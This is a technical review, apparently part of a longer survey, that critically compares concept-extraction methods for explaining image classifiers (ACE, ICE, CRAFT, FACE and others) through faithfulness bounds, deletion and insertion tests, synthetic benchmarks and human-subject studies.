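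Lee and Seung's update rules don't work with the added penalty, so FACE uses gradient steps and sets negative entries to zero after each one. It starts from a non-negative approximation derived from the SVD. Otherwise it mostly follows CRAFT, with 64-pixel crops, pooled activations, 25 concepts and Sobol indices. But it learns only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it can't use misclassified images to look for concepts behind mistakes, as CRAFT can.

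### What the Pinsker bound guarantees

Bhusal and colleagues justify the penalty with Pinsker's inequality:

‖p − q‖₁ ≤ √(2 KL(p ‖ q))

The left side adds up the absolute differences in probability over all classes, so it lies between 0 and 2. A small divergence therefore guarantees similar probabilities. In slides about the method, Bhusal and colleagues make the stronger claim that FACE "guarantees faithfulness of output explanations".

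The inequality guarantees the same label only if the top class leads every other class by more than the limit. In the example, the differences for the first reconstruction add up to 0.92, within the limit of 0.96, but the label changes.

Pinsker's inequality also holds for any two sets of probabilities, including those from CRAFT's or ICE's reconstructions. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the average divergence was 0.220 for FACE and 0.240 for CRAFT. The inequality therefore limits the average difference in probabilities to 0.66 for FACE and 0.69 for CRAFT, so FACE's guarantee is only slightly stronger than the one CRAFT gets without a penalty.

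Bhusal and colleagues say that reconstruction error offers no such guarantee. Their example is a head that multiplies the class scores by a large factor, so that a tiny error in the activations greatly changes the probabilities. But that factor is fixed in any given network. For a linear head, the gap between two class scores can change by at most the length of the error times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. In the cat and dog example, this limit is 0.2 × 10.05 = 2.01, just above the actual change of 2.

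A small enough reconstruction error guarantees the same prediction, but real errors are rarely that small. In the comparison of factorizations by Fel and colleagues, NMF's residual on ResNet-50 was more than half the size of the activations. A limit on how much the prediction could change, based on an error of that size, would rule out very little.

### FACE's results

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on ten ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO (photos of everyday scenes) and four from CelebA (photos of celebrities' faces). The CelebA classes were three hair colours and wearing a hat. The table gives the results for ResNet-34, averaged over five runs. Lower values are better throughout.

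| Dataset | Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Mean squared error | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| ImageNet | KL divergence | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| COCO | Mean squared error | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 |
| COCO | KL divergence | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| CelebA | Mean squared error | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.375 |
| CelebA | KL divergence | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |

FACE had the lowest divergence on every dataset. Its lead over CRAFT was small on ImageNet with ResNet-34 but larger with a second network, MobileNetV2, where the divergence was 0.221 for FACE and 0.400 for CRAFT. On ImageNet, ICE had the smallest reconstruction error but the largest divergence, which fits the argument that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee similar predictions. However, ICE factorizes single positions while the other two factorize pooled crops, so its reconstruction error may not be comparable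 with theirs.

The original ResNet-34 classified all the test images in the COCO class "train" correctly, but it recognised only 40% of them from CRAFT's reconstructions. With FACE, it kept the correct label for all images in every class tested. For "English springer", CRAFT and ICE kept the label too, but the divergence was high, so the network's confidence had changed, which label agreement doesn't measure.

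FACE's divergence is low partly because the solver minimises it directly. Bhusal and colleagues also appear to have measured it on the photos they used to learn the dictionary, where the solver could adjust both the dictionary and the concept coefficients until the output matched. A stricter test would fix the dictionary, solve for the coefficients of new photos by least squares alone, and compare the predictions.

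### How much the penalty contributes

A penalty weight λ of 10⁻⁵ made no measurable difference to the divergence on ImageNet. The average divergence was 0.302 for every λ tried from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻²⁵, which is practically no penalty. Yet Bhusal and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO when they tested different numbers of concepts. They report that a penalty this small improves the deletion and insertion scores.

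Larger weights made the match worse. The divergence rose to 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and to 1.744 at λ = 100,000. With a perfect solver, a heavier penalty on the divergence would never increase it. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the optimisation has difficulty aligning the probabilities of 1,000 classes at once. On CelebA, where the network has only four classes, they could set λ to 100,000, and FACE's divergence was about a fifth of CRAFT's.

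The ImageNet figures are also hard to reconcile. FACE's divergence is 0.220 in the main comparison, but its lowest value in the experiment on λ is 0.302, which is worse than CRAFT's 0.240. Both experiments used 10,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-34 and 25 concepts, so some other setting must have differed. The choice of penalty seems to have had some effect in a further test, where replacing the penalty with the reversed divergence, KL(q ‖ p), raised the result from 0.220 to 0.279, and penalising squared differences in the class scores raised it to 0.315.

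FACE's solver may explain part of its lead. In four of the six combinations of dataset and network, FACE had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT, although CRAFT minimises only that error. If both methods factorized the same activations, CRAFT's solver must have stopped before reaching the best fit. The starting point matters too. For the ImageNet class "golf", FACE reached a divergence of 0.09 from its usual start but 1.49 from a random one, a far larger difference than any between FACE and CRAFT in the main results. This is only one class, but it shows why a fair test of the penalty would run FACE's own solver from the same start with λ = 0.

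### Reconstruction alone can preserve the label

In a follow-up, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) obtained high agreement without any penalty. Their method, LAD, chooses the names of the concepts before it learns their vectors. A language model suggests 25 visual features for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores how well each feature matches each position in the training images. LAD uses these scores as the coefficients U and learns only the dictionary V, by minimising the reconstruction error.

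The table shows how often each network kept its label after reconstruction. Places365 is a dataset of scenes, such as kitchens and forests.

| Network and dataset | LAD | FACE | ICE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 500 ImageNet classes | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-50, 364 Places365 classes | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| MobileNetV3-Large, ImageNet | 99.9% | 85.6% | – | 83.9% |

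On the first two networks, ICE kept the label about as often as FACE. CRAFT's 40% on "train" therefore looks like an extreme case, although an average over 500 classes could hide a few bad ones. On MobileNetV3-Large, FACE lost the label in about one image in seven despite its penalty. Akash and colleagues suspect that FACE and CRAFT don't converge reliably on such compact networks.

They also ran plain NMF, which has neither names nor a penalty, on the same ResNet-34 activations as LAD, and the predicted label stayed the same for almost every image. They argue that a small reconstruction error limits the change in class scores when the head is linear, which contradicts the claim in *FACE* that reconstruction error gives no guarantee. The penalty seems unnecessary for preserving labels at the last layer, at least on some networks.

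### Why label agreement is an easy test

LAD kept the label just as often with 10 concepts as with 100. It did so well with so few concepts that it is unclear how much label agreement can reveal about them.

A dictionary learned from one class tends to produce activations typical of that class. Suppose a head uses the first channel as the score for "zebra" and the second as the score for "horse", and three zebra photos have the activations (5, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 2). If the dictionary's only concept is their average, (4, 1.67), each reconstruction is a positive multiple of that vector and scores higher for zebra than for horse, so all three photos keep their label. Agreement is 100%, although the dictionary contains no information about how the photos differ or which parts of a zebra the network uses.

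A misclassified photo would be a harder test. If a fourth zebra photo has the activations (2, 3), the network calls it a horse, but it would call the closest reconstruction, about (2.8, 1.2), a zebra. FACE's tests include only correctly classified images, even though users often most want to explain mistakes.

The divergence is a stricter test than label agreement because it also reflects changes in confidence. Still, both measures are most informative when the result is bad. If the network no longer predicts "train" from the reconstructed activations of a train image, the concepts can't account for the original prediction, and ranking them by importance won't help.

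### The same output from different concepts

A perfect match doesn't show which concepts the network uses. As in the example of the wheel and road crops, two dictionaries can give the same reconstruction but differ in which concepts affect the class score. FACE's penalty can't distinguish them at any value of λ, because it depends on U and V only through their product.

LAD and plain NMF found different concepts, but the model kept practically every label with either method's reconstructed activations. When Akash and colleagues deleted the concepts in order of importance, LAD scored 0.90 and plain NMF only 0.51, where a higher score means that accuracy fell faster.

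Bhusal and colleagues also claim that when the divergence is small, the class probabilities respond almost linearly to changes in the concepts. But a small divergence only means that the probabilities nearly match before the concepts are changed. Even with a perfect reconstruction, the probabilities would respond to a change just as they do in the original network, including the nonlinear effect of the softmax. If two classes are tied, for instance, raising one class's score by 1 increases its probability from 50% to 73%, and raising the score by another 1 increases the probability only to 88%.

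These limits matter when the methods disagree about what a network relies on. For the class "gray hair" in CelebA, CRAFT's top concept was hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. This is plausible, since wrinkles and grey hair tend to go together. But FACE's closer match to the network's output doesn't prove it, because a different dictionary could match the output equally well. Editing the photos would be a more direct test. If the network relies mainly on the face, darkening the hair should barely lower the score for grey hair, and smoothing the wrinkles should lower it a lot.

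*FaCT* (2025) instead changes the network itself, so that an analyst can trace each concept's contribution to the class score and display it on the input image. This change lowered ImageNet performance by less than 3%. The method suits analysts who can choose a new network, but explaining an existing ResNet-50 still depends on the reconstruction.

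## Removing concepts, and tests where the right answer is known

Removing a concept and checking whether the prediction changes tests whether the prediction depends on that concept. This is more direct than checking reconstructed activations, which can preserve every prediction without showing which concepts those predictions depend on. Ghorbani and colleagues deleted the pixels of each concept's segments from the image. For CRAFT, Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the activations by setting their coefficients to zero.

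Deleting a concept's pixels and setting its coefficient to zero can lower the class score by different amounts. Suppose a photo shows a zebra's leg, and the stripes contribute 4 points to the score and the shape of the leg contributes 1. Both concepts occupy the same pixels, so deleting those pixels lowers the score by 5 points, whichever concept the analyst meant to remove. Setting the coefficient for stripes to zero lowers it by only 4.

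Deleting pixels tests the whole network, because the edited image passes through both the encoder E and the head H. But the deletion leaves a hole with its own edges, and the network may respond to the hole. Setting a coefficient to zero leaves no hole, but it tests only H, and the altered activations may be ones that no photo would produce.

### Deleting the pixels of a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two measures from work on heatmaps. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the network to predict the class. The smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

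"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" took 1,000 ImageNet validation images from the 100 classes it had explained and segmented them at several resolutions, as ACE does. It assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. It then deleted the concepts from each image one at a time, starting with the highest TCAV score, or added them in the same order.

The top five concepts were enough to restore about 80% of the original accuracy. Deleting them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. If the original accuracy were 75%, the network would reach about 60% with only the top five concepts and less than 15% without them. Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted the results with the concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance.

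Five concepts may cover much of the image, though. Every segment goes to some concept, however poor the match, so together the concepts cover the whole image. If 15 of ACE's 25 clusters remained after the clean-up and all were equally large, the top five would cover a third of the image, and deleting that much could cause errors regardless of what the deleted part showed. The random order controls for the number of concepts but not their size, and Ghorbani and colleagues don't report how much area the top five covered. Deleting equally large regions that belong to other concepts would be a better control.

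### Four concepts on a blank image

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognize a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement. For each class, they made 100 images by placing segments from the four most important concepts at random on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. For example, it could recognize the class from scattered pieces of zebra skin, lionfish or basketball jersey.

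With 1,000 classes, random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. (The paper gives 0.001%, which is probably a mistake for the fraction 0.001.) The result fits other findings that image classifiers rely heavily on textures and local features.

But 0.1% is easy to beat, since even an unimportant segment from a zebra photo, such as dry grass, might lead the network to predict "zebra" more often than that. Stitching together the four least important concepts would have been a more informative comparison. The coarsest segments can also contain whole objects, so some stitched images may have included a nearly complete animal, with its parts in the usual arrangement. And since each image contained all four concepts, the test can't show which of them the network needed.

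### Deleting coefficients in order of importance

The CRAFT paper uses deletion and insertion to compare two rankings of the same concepts, one by total Sobol index and one by TCAV score. Fel and colleagues removed or restored the concepts in each order and recorded the class score. They used a later version of ResNet-50 and 100,000 ImageNet images, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

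The Sobol order gave steeper curves on both tests. It also did so when the concepts came from PCA or from two other factorizations, ICA and RCA, so the advantage doesn't depend on NMF. Fel and colleagues plot the curves but don't report the areas under them, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The Sobol index should have some advantage, because it already measures the effect of shrinking the coefficients. With a linear head, the TCAV score also can't rank concepts that all raise the class score. If three concepts contribute 8, 1 and 1 points, breaking the tie at random would delete the largest one first only a third of the time, whereas the Sobol index always ranks it first.

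Fel and colleagues wanted the experiment to confirm that Sobol indices are the better importance score and that the concepts are faithful to the model. It supports the first claim. But both orders use the same dictionary, so the gap between their curves is no evidence that the dictionary contains the right concepts.

In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues ran the tests on eight importance scores at each of ResNet-50's four blocks, averaging over ten classes. They also used μFidelity, which removes random sets of concepts. On average, results on all three measures were better towards the end of the network.

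Mathematics partly explains that trend. After the last block the head is linear, and Fel and colleagues had proved that four importance scores are optimal on all three tests in that case. At earlier blocks, there may be no single order that is best for both deletion and insertion, as in the example of the two fur concepts. A worse result there may come from the head rather than the concepts.

### FACE's deletion score runs the other way

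Researchers usually summarise a deletion curve by the area under it, so a lower value is better. In the FACE paper, Bhusal and colleagues instead report the area above the curve, so a higher value is better, and they record accuracy rather than the class score.

Suppose there are three concepts, and accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, 10% and 0% as they are deleted one by one. The area under the curve is 0.33 and the area above it is 0.67. If the concepts are deleted in a worse order, accuracy falls to 90%, 60% and 0%, and the two areas swap. A deletion score of 0.67 is therefore the better result in the FACE paper but the worse one in the 2023 framework.

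The table gives the scores for ResNet-34, averaged over five runs. Higher is better for every score. The Gini index measures how unequally importance is distributed among the concepts, and is close to 1 when a few concepts have nearly all of it.

| Dataset | Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Insertion | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet | Deletion (area above) | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
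| ImageNet | Gini index | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.895 |
| COCO | Insertion | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| COCO | Deletion (area above) | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| COCO | Gini index | 0.623 | 0.874 | 0.947 |
| CelebA | Insertion | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| CelebA | Deletion (area above) | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
| CelebA | Gini index | 0.662 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

FACE has the best score in every row. It also leads on MobileNetV2, where the deletion scores on ImageNet were 0.346 for ICE, 0.646 for CRAFT and 0.882 for FACE.

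All methods scored lower on deletion for CelebA. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that a network with only four classes depends less on any one concept. Having only four classes also limits how far accuracy can fall. Once every concept is gone, the activations are all zero, so a linear head returns only its biases and predicts the same class for every image. If the four classes have equally many images, accuracy ends at 25%, which leaves less area above the curve. On ImageNet, with 1,000 possible classes, the constant prediction may not match any of the ten tested classes, so accuracy can end at zero.

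Bhusal and colleagues also varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50. The scores on ImageNet and COCO rose sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off. Part of this rise would occur even if the extra concepts did nothing. If a single concept decides the prediction, accuracy falls to zero when that concept is removed. With k concepts, this first removal takes up 1/k of the horizontal axis, so the area above the curve is 1 − 1/(2k). This is 0.90 for 5 concepts, 0.98 for 25 and 0.99 for 50.

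The choice of penalty weight may also have helped FACE. For the experiment on the number of concepts, Bhusal and colleagues picked weights that had already given high insertion and deletion scores. It would be fairer to choose the weight on one set of images and report the scores on another.

### A steep curve can come from a merged concept

ICE, CRAFT and FACE have different dictionaries, so the table compares the dictionaries as well as the order of the concepts. But a dictionary can produce a steep curve by putting most of the evidence for a class into one concept.

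For example, one of the two crops of a wheel and a road has the activations (2, 1, 3), which equal 2 units of wheel, (1, 0, 1), plus 1 unit of road, (0, 1, 1). Another exact dictionary uses the two crops as its concepts, so this crop contains 1 unit of the first concept and none of the second. If the head adds the first two channels, the crop scores 3.

| Dictionary | All concepts | After the first deletion | After the second deletion |
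|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and road | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The two crops | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows use the same network and the same reconstruction. The second dictionary does better on deletion because its first concept mixes wheel and road, but an analyst would learn less from it about whether the wheel or the road matters more. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one concept for the whole zebra has a perfect deletion curve but explains almost nothing.

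The FACE results fit this pattern. In all six combinations of dataset and network, the methods rank in the same order on deletion as on the Gini index. A high Gini index means that a few concepts have most of the importance, so deleting those first will almost inevitably cause a steep drop. Bhusal and colleagues count a high Gini index as a separate advantage because an explanation with few important concepts is easier to follow, but the two results are better read as one finding, that FACE concentrates the prediction in fewer concepts. Neither result shows whether those concepts are natural units of what the network computes.

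### The residual and unfamiliar activations

Deletion normally starts from the reconstructed activations, which already lack the residual. In the earlier St Bernard example, the head adds the first and third channels. The photo's activations, (1, 6, 3), therefore score 4, but their reconstruction scores only 3. Deleting the face concept, (2, 0, 1), lowers the score from 3 to 0, so the face appears to account for the whole score.

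One could instead subtract the concepts from the original activations. Removing the face then leaves (−1, 6, 2), and the score falls from 4 to 1. Removing the grass as well doesn't change the score. The remaining score of 1 shows that the dictionary has missed part of the evidence, which isn't visible in the usual curve. But subtraction can also produce values such as −1, which a layer with a ReLU never outputs. This hardly matters with a linear head, but it could with a deeper one.

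Deletion can also give the head activations it has never received. Every deletion curve ends with nearly all channels at zero, which no ordinary photo produces. Suppose the total activation lies between 8 and 12 for all real photos, and one unit in the head responds only when the total is below 5. That unit will affect the second half of a deletion curve even though it has never affected a prediction for a real photo.

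In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues measured how far complete reconstructions lie from real activations, but didn't measure this for reconstructions with concepts missing. Repeating the measurement after each deletion would show where a curve stops being informative. Another option is to replace a coefficient with its value in a different photo instead of with zero. This keeps each coefficient within its normal range, though the combination may still be unusual.

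### CRAFT on a network with random weights

Removal tests can't establish that the concepts are right, so it helps to look at cases where the right answer is known in advance. The simplest case is an untrained network, which has learned nothing. If a method finds engines and saw blades in such a network, those concepts must come from the photos or the method.

Fel and colleagues tried this with CRAFT by giving a ResNet-50 random weights and extracting the three most important concepts for "chain saw". These concepts consisted mainly of patches with similar colours, whereas those from the trained network were recognisable things such as an engine, a blade and a head. They conclude that CRAFT passes the check.

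The evidence is limited to three concepts from one class, which Fel and colleagues judged by eye. A numerical version could compare which crops have the highest coefficients, but not the concept vectors, because the channels of two networks don't correspond. If the crops for "blade" overlap no more between the trained and the random network than two random selections would, the trained weights are responsible for the concept.

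Passing is also only a minimum requirement. It shows that CRAFT's output depends on what the network has learned, but doesn't show that the output describes it correctly.

### Images with planted shapes

With synthetic images, a researcher decides which shapes appear and which of them determine the class. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used such a dataset, in which only five of the shapes matter to the class. It compared several discovery methods by how many of the correct concepts they returned. People looked at the image parts that best matched each concept vector and identified the shape. As a second check, an automated score measured how well the vector separated the shapes.

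With the paper's own method, each concept's six best matches all contained the same shape, and the five concepts together covered all five relevant shapes. The irrelevant shapes make the test harder, because a method that only describes what the images contain would also return them.

Even with synthetic images, we know which shape determines the class but not which shape the network uses. If most images with a cross also happened to contain a circle, the network could rely on the circle instead. To check this, one can redraw the same image without the cross, which removes the shape completely and leaves no hole. If the score falls by 5 points and the matching concept's contribution is only 2, the explanation understates how much the network depends on the cross.

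Deciding which concepts are correct can be difficult even with planted shapes. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) notes that different sets of concepts may represent the same images equally well, so a single predefined list isn't enough to judge a method. It trains a classifier with concepts built in and tests it on synthetic shapes, using cluster centres and principal components as baselines. Its own concepts located the shapes fairly precisely, but one concept usually covered several shapes. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because if a cross and a circle always lead to the same class, the network may represent them in the same way, as with the parachute's canopy and cords at a late layer.

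### Testing where a concept is

*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) is designed to find concepts that can be located in an image. It enlarges the feature maps of several layers to the size of the image and joins them, so every pixel has one list of channel values. Two layers with 256 and 2,048 channels, for example, give a list of 2,304 values. K-means then groups the pixels, and each cluster centre is a concept. ECLAD uses clustering, as ACE does, and positions, as ICE does, but it doesn't require the user to choose a single layer.

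Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested ECLAD on synthetic datasets in which every pixel is labelled with the component it belongs to. They wanted to avoid the confirmation bias that can arise when people judge concepts by eye. They report that ECLAD outperformed the alternatives on both synthetic and real datasets.

A test based on pixels may favour a method that works on pixels. Suppose the planted shape is a disc 20 pixels across, and a method with a 7 by 7 grid finds exactly the right cell. The disc covers about 314 pixels and the cell covers 1,024, so the overlap divided by the combined area is at most 31%. A concept could match exactly what the network detects and still score badly because its map is coarse.

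A follow-up, *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues, 2023), applied a faster version of the method to textiles, carbon-fibre parts and solar modules. The extracted concepts matched the cues human experts would use. That is encouraging, but real photographs have no planted answer to check the concepts against. A network might also rely on something experts would never consider, such as the lighting, which the paper names as a possible bias in textile inspection.

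An experiment with time series shows that finding the planted pattern is not always the same as finding what the model uses. *CENDRe* (2026) compared several versions of its method with ECLAD-ts, a version of ECLAD for time series, on nine synthetic datasets with local patterns. One score measured how well the concepts matched the planted patterns, and the other measured how well they followed the importance of each time step to the model. The table shows the average scores, where higher is better.

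| Method | Match with planted pattern | Match with importance to the model |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 |
| CENDRe with k-means | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| CENDRe with silhouette selection | about 0.65 | 0.792 |
| CENDRe with HDBSCAN | about 0.63 | 0.858 |

The methods rank in the opposite order in the second column from the first. ECLAD-ts marked broad stretches of the series, which covered the planted pattern but didn't match the parts the model relied on. It also had an advantage on the first score, because the experiment used the number of concepts that gave it the best match with the planted patterns. An analyst with real data couldn't choose the number this way.

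The importance of each time step is an estimate, so the second score isn't a direct measure of faithfulness either. The result also comes from the developers of the winning method and may not hold for images. The result is still a good reason to report both scores when testing ACE, ICE or CRAFT on planted shapes.

### Comparisons by developers of other methods

Researchers outside the teams behind ACE, ICE and CRAFT have usually compared these methods with alternatives while introducing a new method of their own. This is true of FACE, ECLAD and a line of work that defines concepts differently.

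*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) represents a concept by several directions instead of one. It clusters the feature vectors and then finds the main directions in which each cluster extends, which together span a subspace. Suppose clear sky activates the first channel and cloud the second, and a partly cloudy sky has the activations (2, 3). If the concept of sky is the single vector (1, 1), the closest multiple of it is (2.5, 2.5), while a concept with two directions can reproduce (2, 3) exactly.

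MCD also defines importance to satisfy a completeness relation, which ties the concepts to the model's whole output. ICE does something similar at the last layer by including the residual when it splits the class score. Ordinary deletion curves have no such tie to the whole output, so they can look excellent even when the dictionary leaves out much of the evidence.

Concepts with several directions complicate removal tests, however. If each concept has ten directions, deleting five concepts removes 50 directions, compared with five in CRAFT. The score would probably fall faster for that reason alone. A fair comparison would plot the curves against the number of directions or the amount of activation removed, rather than the number of concepts.

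Grobrügge and colleagues found that MCD's explanations can be hard for people to understand, so they developed it further into HU-MCD, which keeps the completeness relation and adds the masking that avoids ACE's grey fill. They conclude that HU-MCD gives more precise and reliable explanations than existing methods. Even if it is clearly better, that wouldn't show how ACE, ICE and CRAFT compare with one another. To test that, someone without a competing method could train one network on images with planted shapes, redraw the images without each shape in turn, and check which method's importance scores best predict the change in the network's output.

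## Whether people recognise the concepts and predict the model better

Removal tests measure only how the network responds, so they need no human participants. To test whether concepts mean anything to people, researchers have used three kinds of task: spotting the example that doesn't belong to a concept, naming a concept or matching it to an image, and predicting the network's output on new images. Prediction is the most demanding, because someone can see that a set of purple patches belongs together and name it easily without knowing how the network will classify the next photo.

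### Finding the odd one out

Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images, five of them from one concept, and asked them to pick the one that didn't belong. Each person answered 15 questions about ACE's concepts and 15 about hand-labelled concepts. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

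These scores differ by 0.3 of a question per person and are so close to 100% that the test can't show which concepts are more coherent. The result also applies only to the segments ACE keeps after its clean-up, not to whole clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues found a few incoherent concepts, but none was among the five most important for any of their 100 classes.

For CRAFT, Fel and colleagues used a similar task to check whether recursion produces more coherent concepts. Each of their 73 volunteers answered 15 questions about concepts and 15 about sub-concepts. Each question showed five crops from the same class, one of which came from a different concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

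| Participants | Concepts | Sub-concepts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 people working in machine learning | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| 37 people without that background | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

Both groups did better with sub-concepts, but the difference was statistically significant only for the people without a machine learning background.

CRAFT's scores are far below ACE's 99%, but this doesn't mean that its concepts are less coherent, because the difficulty of the task depends on the intruder. A dog's ear is much easier to spot among wheels than among patches of the same dog's fur. A fair comparison would need the same kind of intruder for both methods.

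In a second task, the volunteers saw a crop and two groups that contained it, the original concept and one of its sub-concepts. They chose the group that suited the crop better. Both audiences chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. But any finer grouping has an advantage in this task. If someone split a concept of wheels by colour, a red wheel would fit better among red wheels than among wheels in general, even if the network ignored colour.

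People can also score well on intruder tests when the concepts reflect nothing the network has learned. For example, CRAFT found colour patches in a network with random weights, and a red patch among four green ones would be very easy to spot.

### Naming and matching concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose the more meaningful of two sets of images. One set had four segments from a single ACE concept, and the other had four random segments from the same class. People chose the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

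For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They probably saw the same thing and differed only over how much of it the concept covered. The difference still matters for understanding the network, because turning a person away from the camera should weaken the concept if the network responds to faces, but may not if it responds to people in general.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, k-means (as a stand-in for ACE) and PCA in a matching task. They recruited 157 people online and randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each combination of the three methods and three networks. Participants saw an image with one area highlighted and picked the matching concept from five concepts of the same class, each illustrated by five example images. After five practice images, each person answered 15 questions, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

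| Network | NMF | K-means | PCA | p-value, NMF against k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

NMF clearly beat PCA on all three networks, but beat k-means significantly only on Inception-V3. K-means beat PCA on the two ResNet-50 networks and did not differ significantly from it on Inception-V3.

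Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as clustering's. The averages fit that conclusion, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected with about 17 people per group. On the first network, NMF's 8-point lead was borderline significant before correcting for the three comparisons (uncorrected p ≈ 0.05).

Two choices raised the scores. First, Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%. If everyone had guessed, those remaining would have averaged about 27%, so PCA's 38% is closer to guessing than it looks. Second, they took each test image from the 10% of images in which the chosen concept was strongest. People may find it harder to recognise the same concept in a typical photo.

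The participants also described each concept in one or two words, and Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions were in meaning. On the two ImageNet networks, the three factorizations didn't differ significantly. On the bird network, NMF and k-means both had an average similarity of 0.70, and PCA had 0.59.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On the first network, people who saw PCA's concepts were right 38% of the time but reported 78% confidence, about as much as the NMF group. On Inception-V3, the NMF group was the most accurate and the least confident, although the differences in confidence weren't significant. Researchers therefore need to test whether people understand a concept instead of just asking them.

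People can struggle to match a concept's examples with a new image even when the examples look alike. Participants in the intruder test had near-perfect scores on ACE concepts, but in the test by Grobrügge and colleagues, people matched fewer than half of the regions to the right ACE concept.

### Predicting what the network will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, proposed a benchmark based on prediction. People first study some images together with the network's output and an explanation. They then see new images without explanations and guess the network's output. Their guess counts as correct if it matches the network, even if the network is wrong. The score is

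utility = accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

A utility of 1.2 means that the explanations made people 20% more accurate, for instance 72% instead of 60%. The test images come without explanations because an explanation could reveal the answer. For example, people might guess from a heatmap outlining a wolf's ears that the network predicted "wolf", even if they had learned nothing about how it decides.

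Each person completes three sessions, with five training images and seven test images in each. Each person sees explanations from only one method, so practice with one method can't help them with another. A control group sees heatmaps of visually striking regions, which contain no information about the network. This separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of having something extra to look at.

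The benchmark has three scenarios, each with two possible answers:

- In "husky or wolf", the network relies on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A good explanation should reveal this bias.
- In "leaves", the network classifies leaves that people without training find hard to tell apart. The explanation should reveal what the network looks for.
- In "foxes", the network distinguishes kit foxes from red foxes, and it misclassified half of the images. The explanation should help people anticipate its mistakes.

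Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap methods on 1,150 people. Fel and colleagues later used the same procedure to test ACE and CRAFT. Colin and Fel worked on both papers, so the team tested its own method on its own benchmark. Fel and colleagues also tested CRAFT without heatmaps, because ACE describes only the class and doesn't mark its concepts in individual images.

The table shows the utility scores, with the average accuracy over the three sessions in brackets. The best heatmap method was Grad-CAM for "husky or wolf" and a simple gradient map for "foxes". Two methods tied for first on "leaves".

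| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 (62%) | 1.00 (75%) | 1.00 (60%) |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 (82%) | 1.13 (85%) | 1.00 (60%) |
| ACE | 1.15 (71%) | 1.05 (79%) | 0.78 (47%) |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 (85%) | 1.12 (85%) | 0.88 (53%) |
| CRAFT | 1.53 (94%) | 1.15 (86%) | 0.87 (52%) |

CRAFT helped most with the husky and wolf network, where it raised people's accuracy at predicting the model from 62% to 94%. A crop of snow shows directly that the background matters, whereas a heatmap only marks an area that happens to contain snow. CRAFT also did much better than ACE when it was shown without heatmaps. This is the fairest comparison, because neither group saw where the concepts were in the training images. The result doesn't show that NMF was responsible, since the two methods also differ in how they cut up the images and score importance.

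On "leaves", CRAFT beats the best heatmaps by about one percentage point, or about a quarter of an image for each person who judged 21 test images. Fel and colleagues write that CRAFT "significantly improves on two of the three test scenarios", but their results table gives no error margins.

On "foxes", no group that saw explanations did better than the control group, which saw none. The CRAFT and ACE groups did worse, at about the level of guessing. The network misclassified half of the images, so even someone who recognised every fox would predict its output correctly only half the time. The control group reached 56%, so the extra material may have distracted the CRAFT and ACE groups and caused some of their drop.

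The groups for ACE and the two versions of CRAFT were small, with 22 to 32 people each. Fel and colleagues give a total of 84 people for "husky or wolf", but the group sizes they list add up to 76 (32 for CRAFT and 22 for each of the other two). The totals for the other two scenarios match the group sizes.

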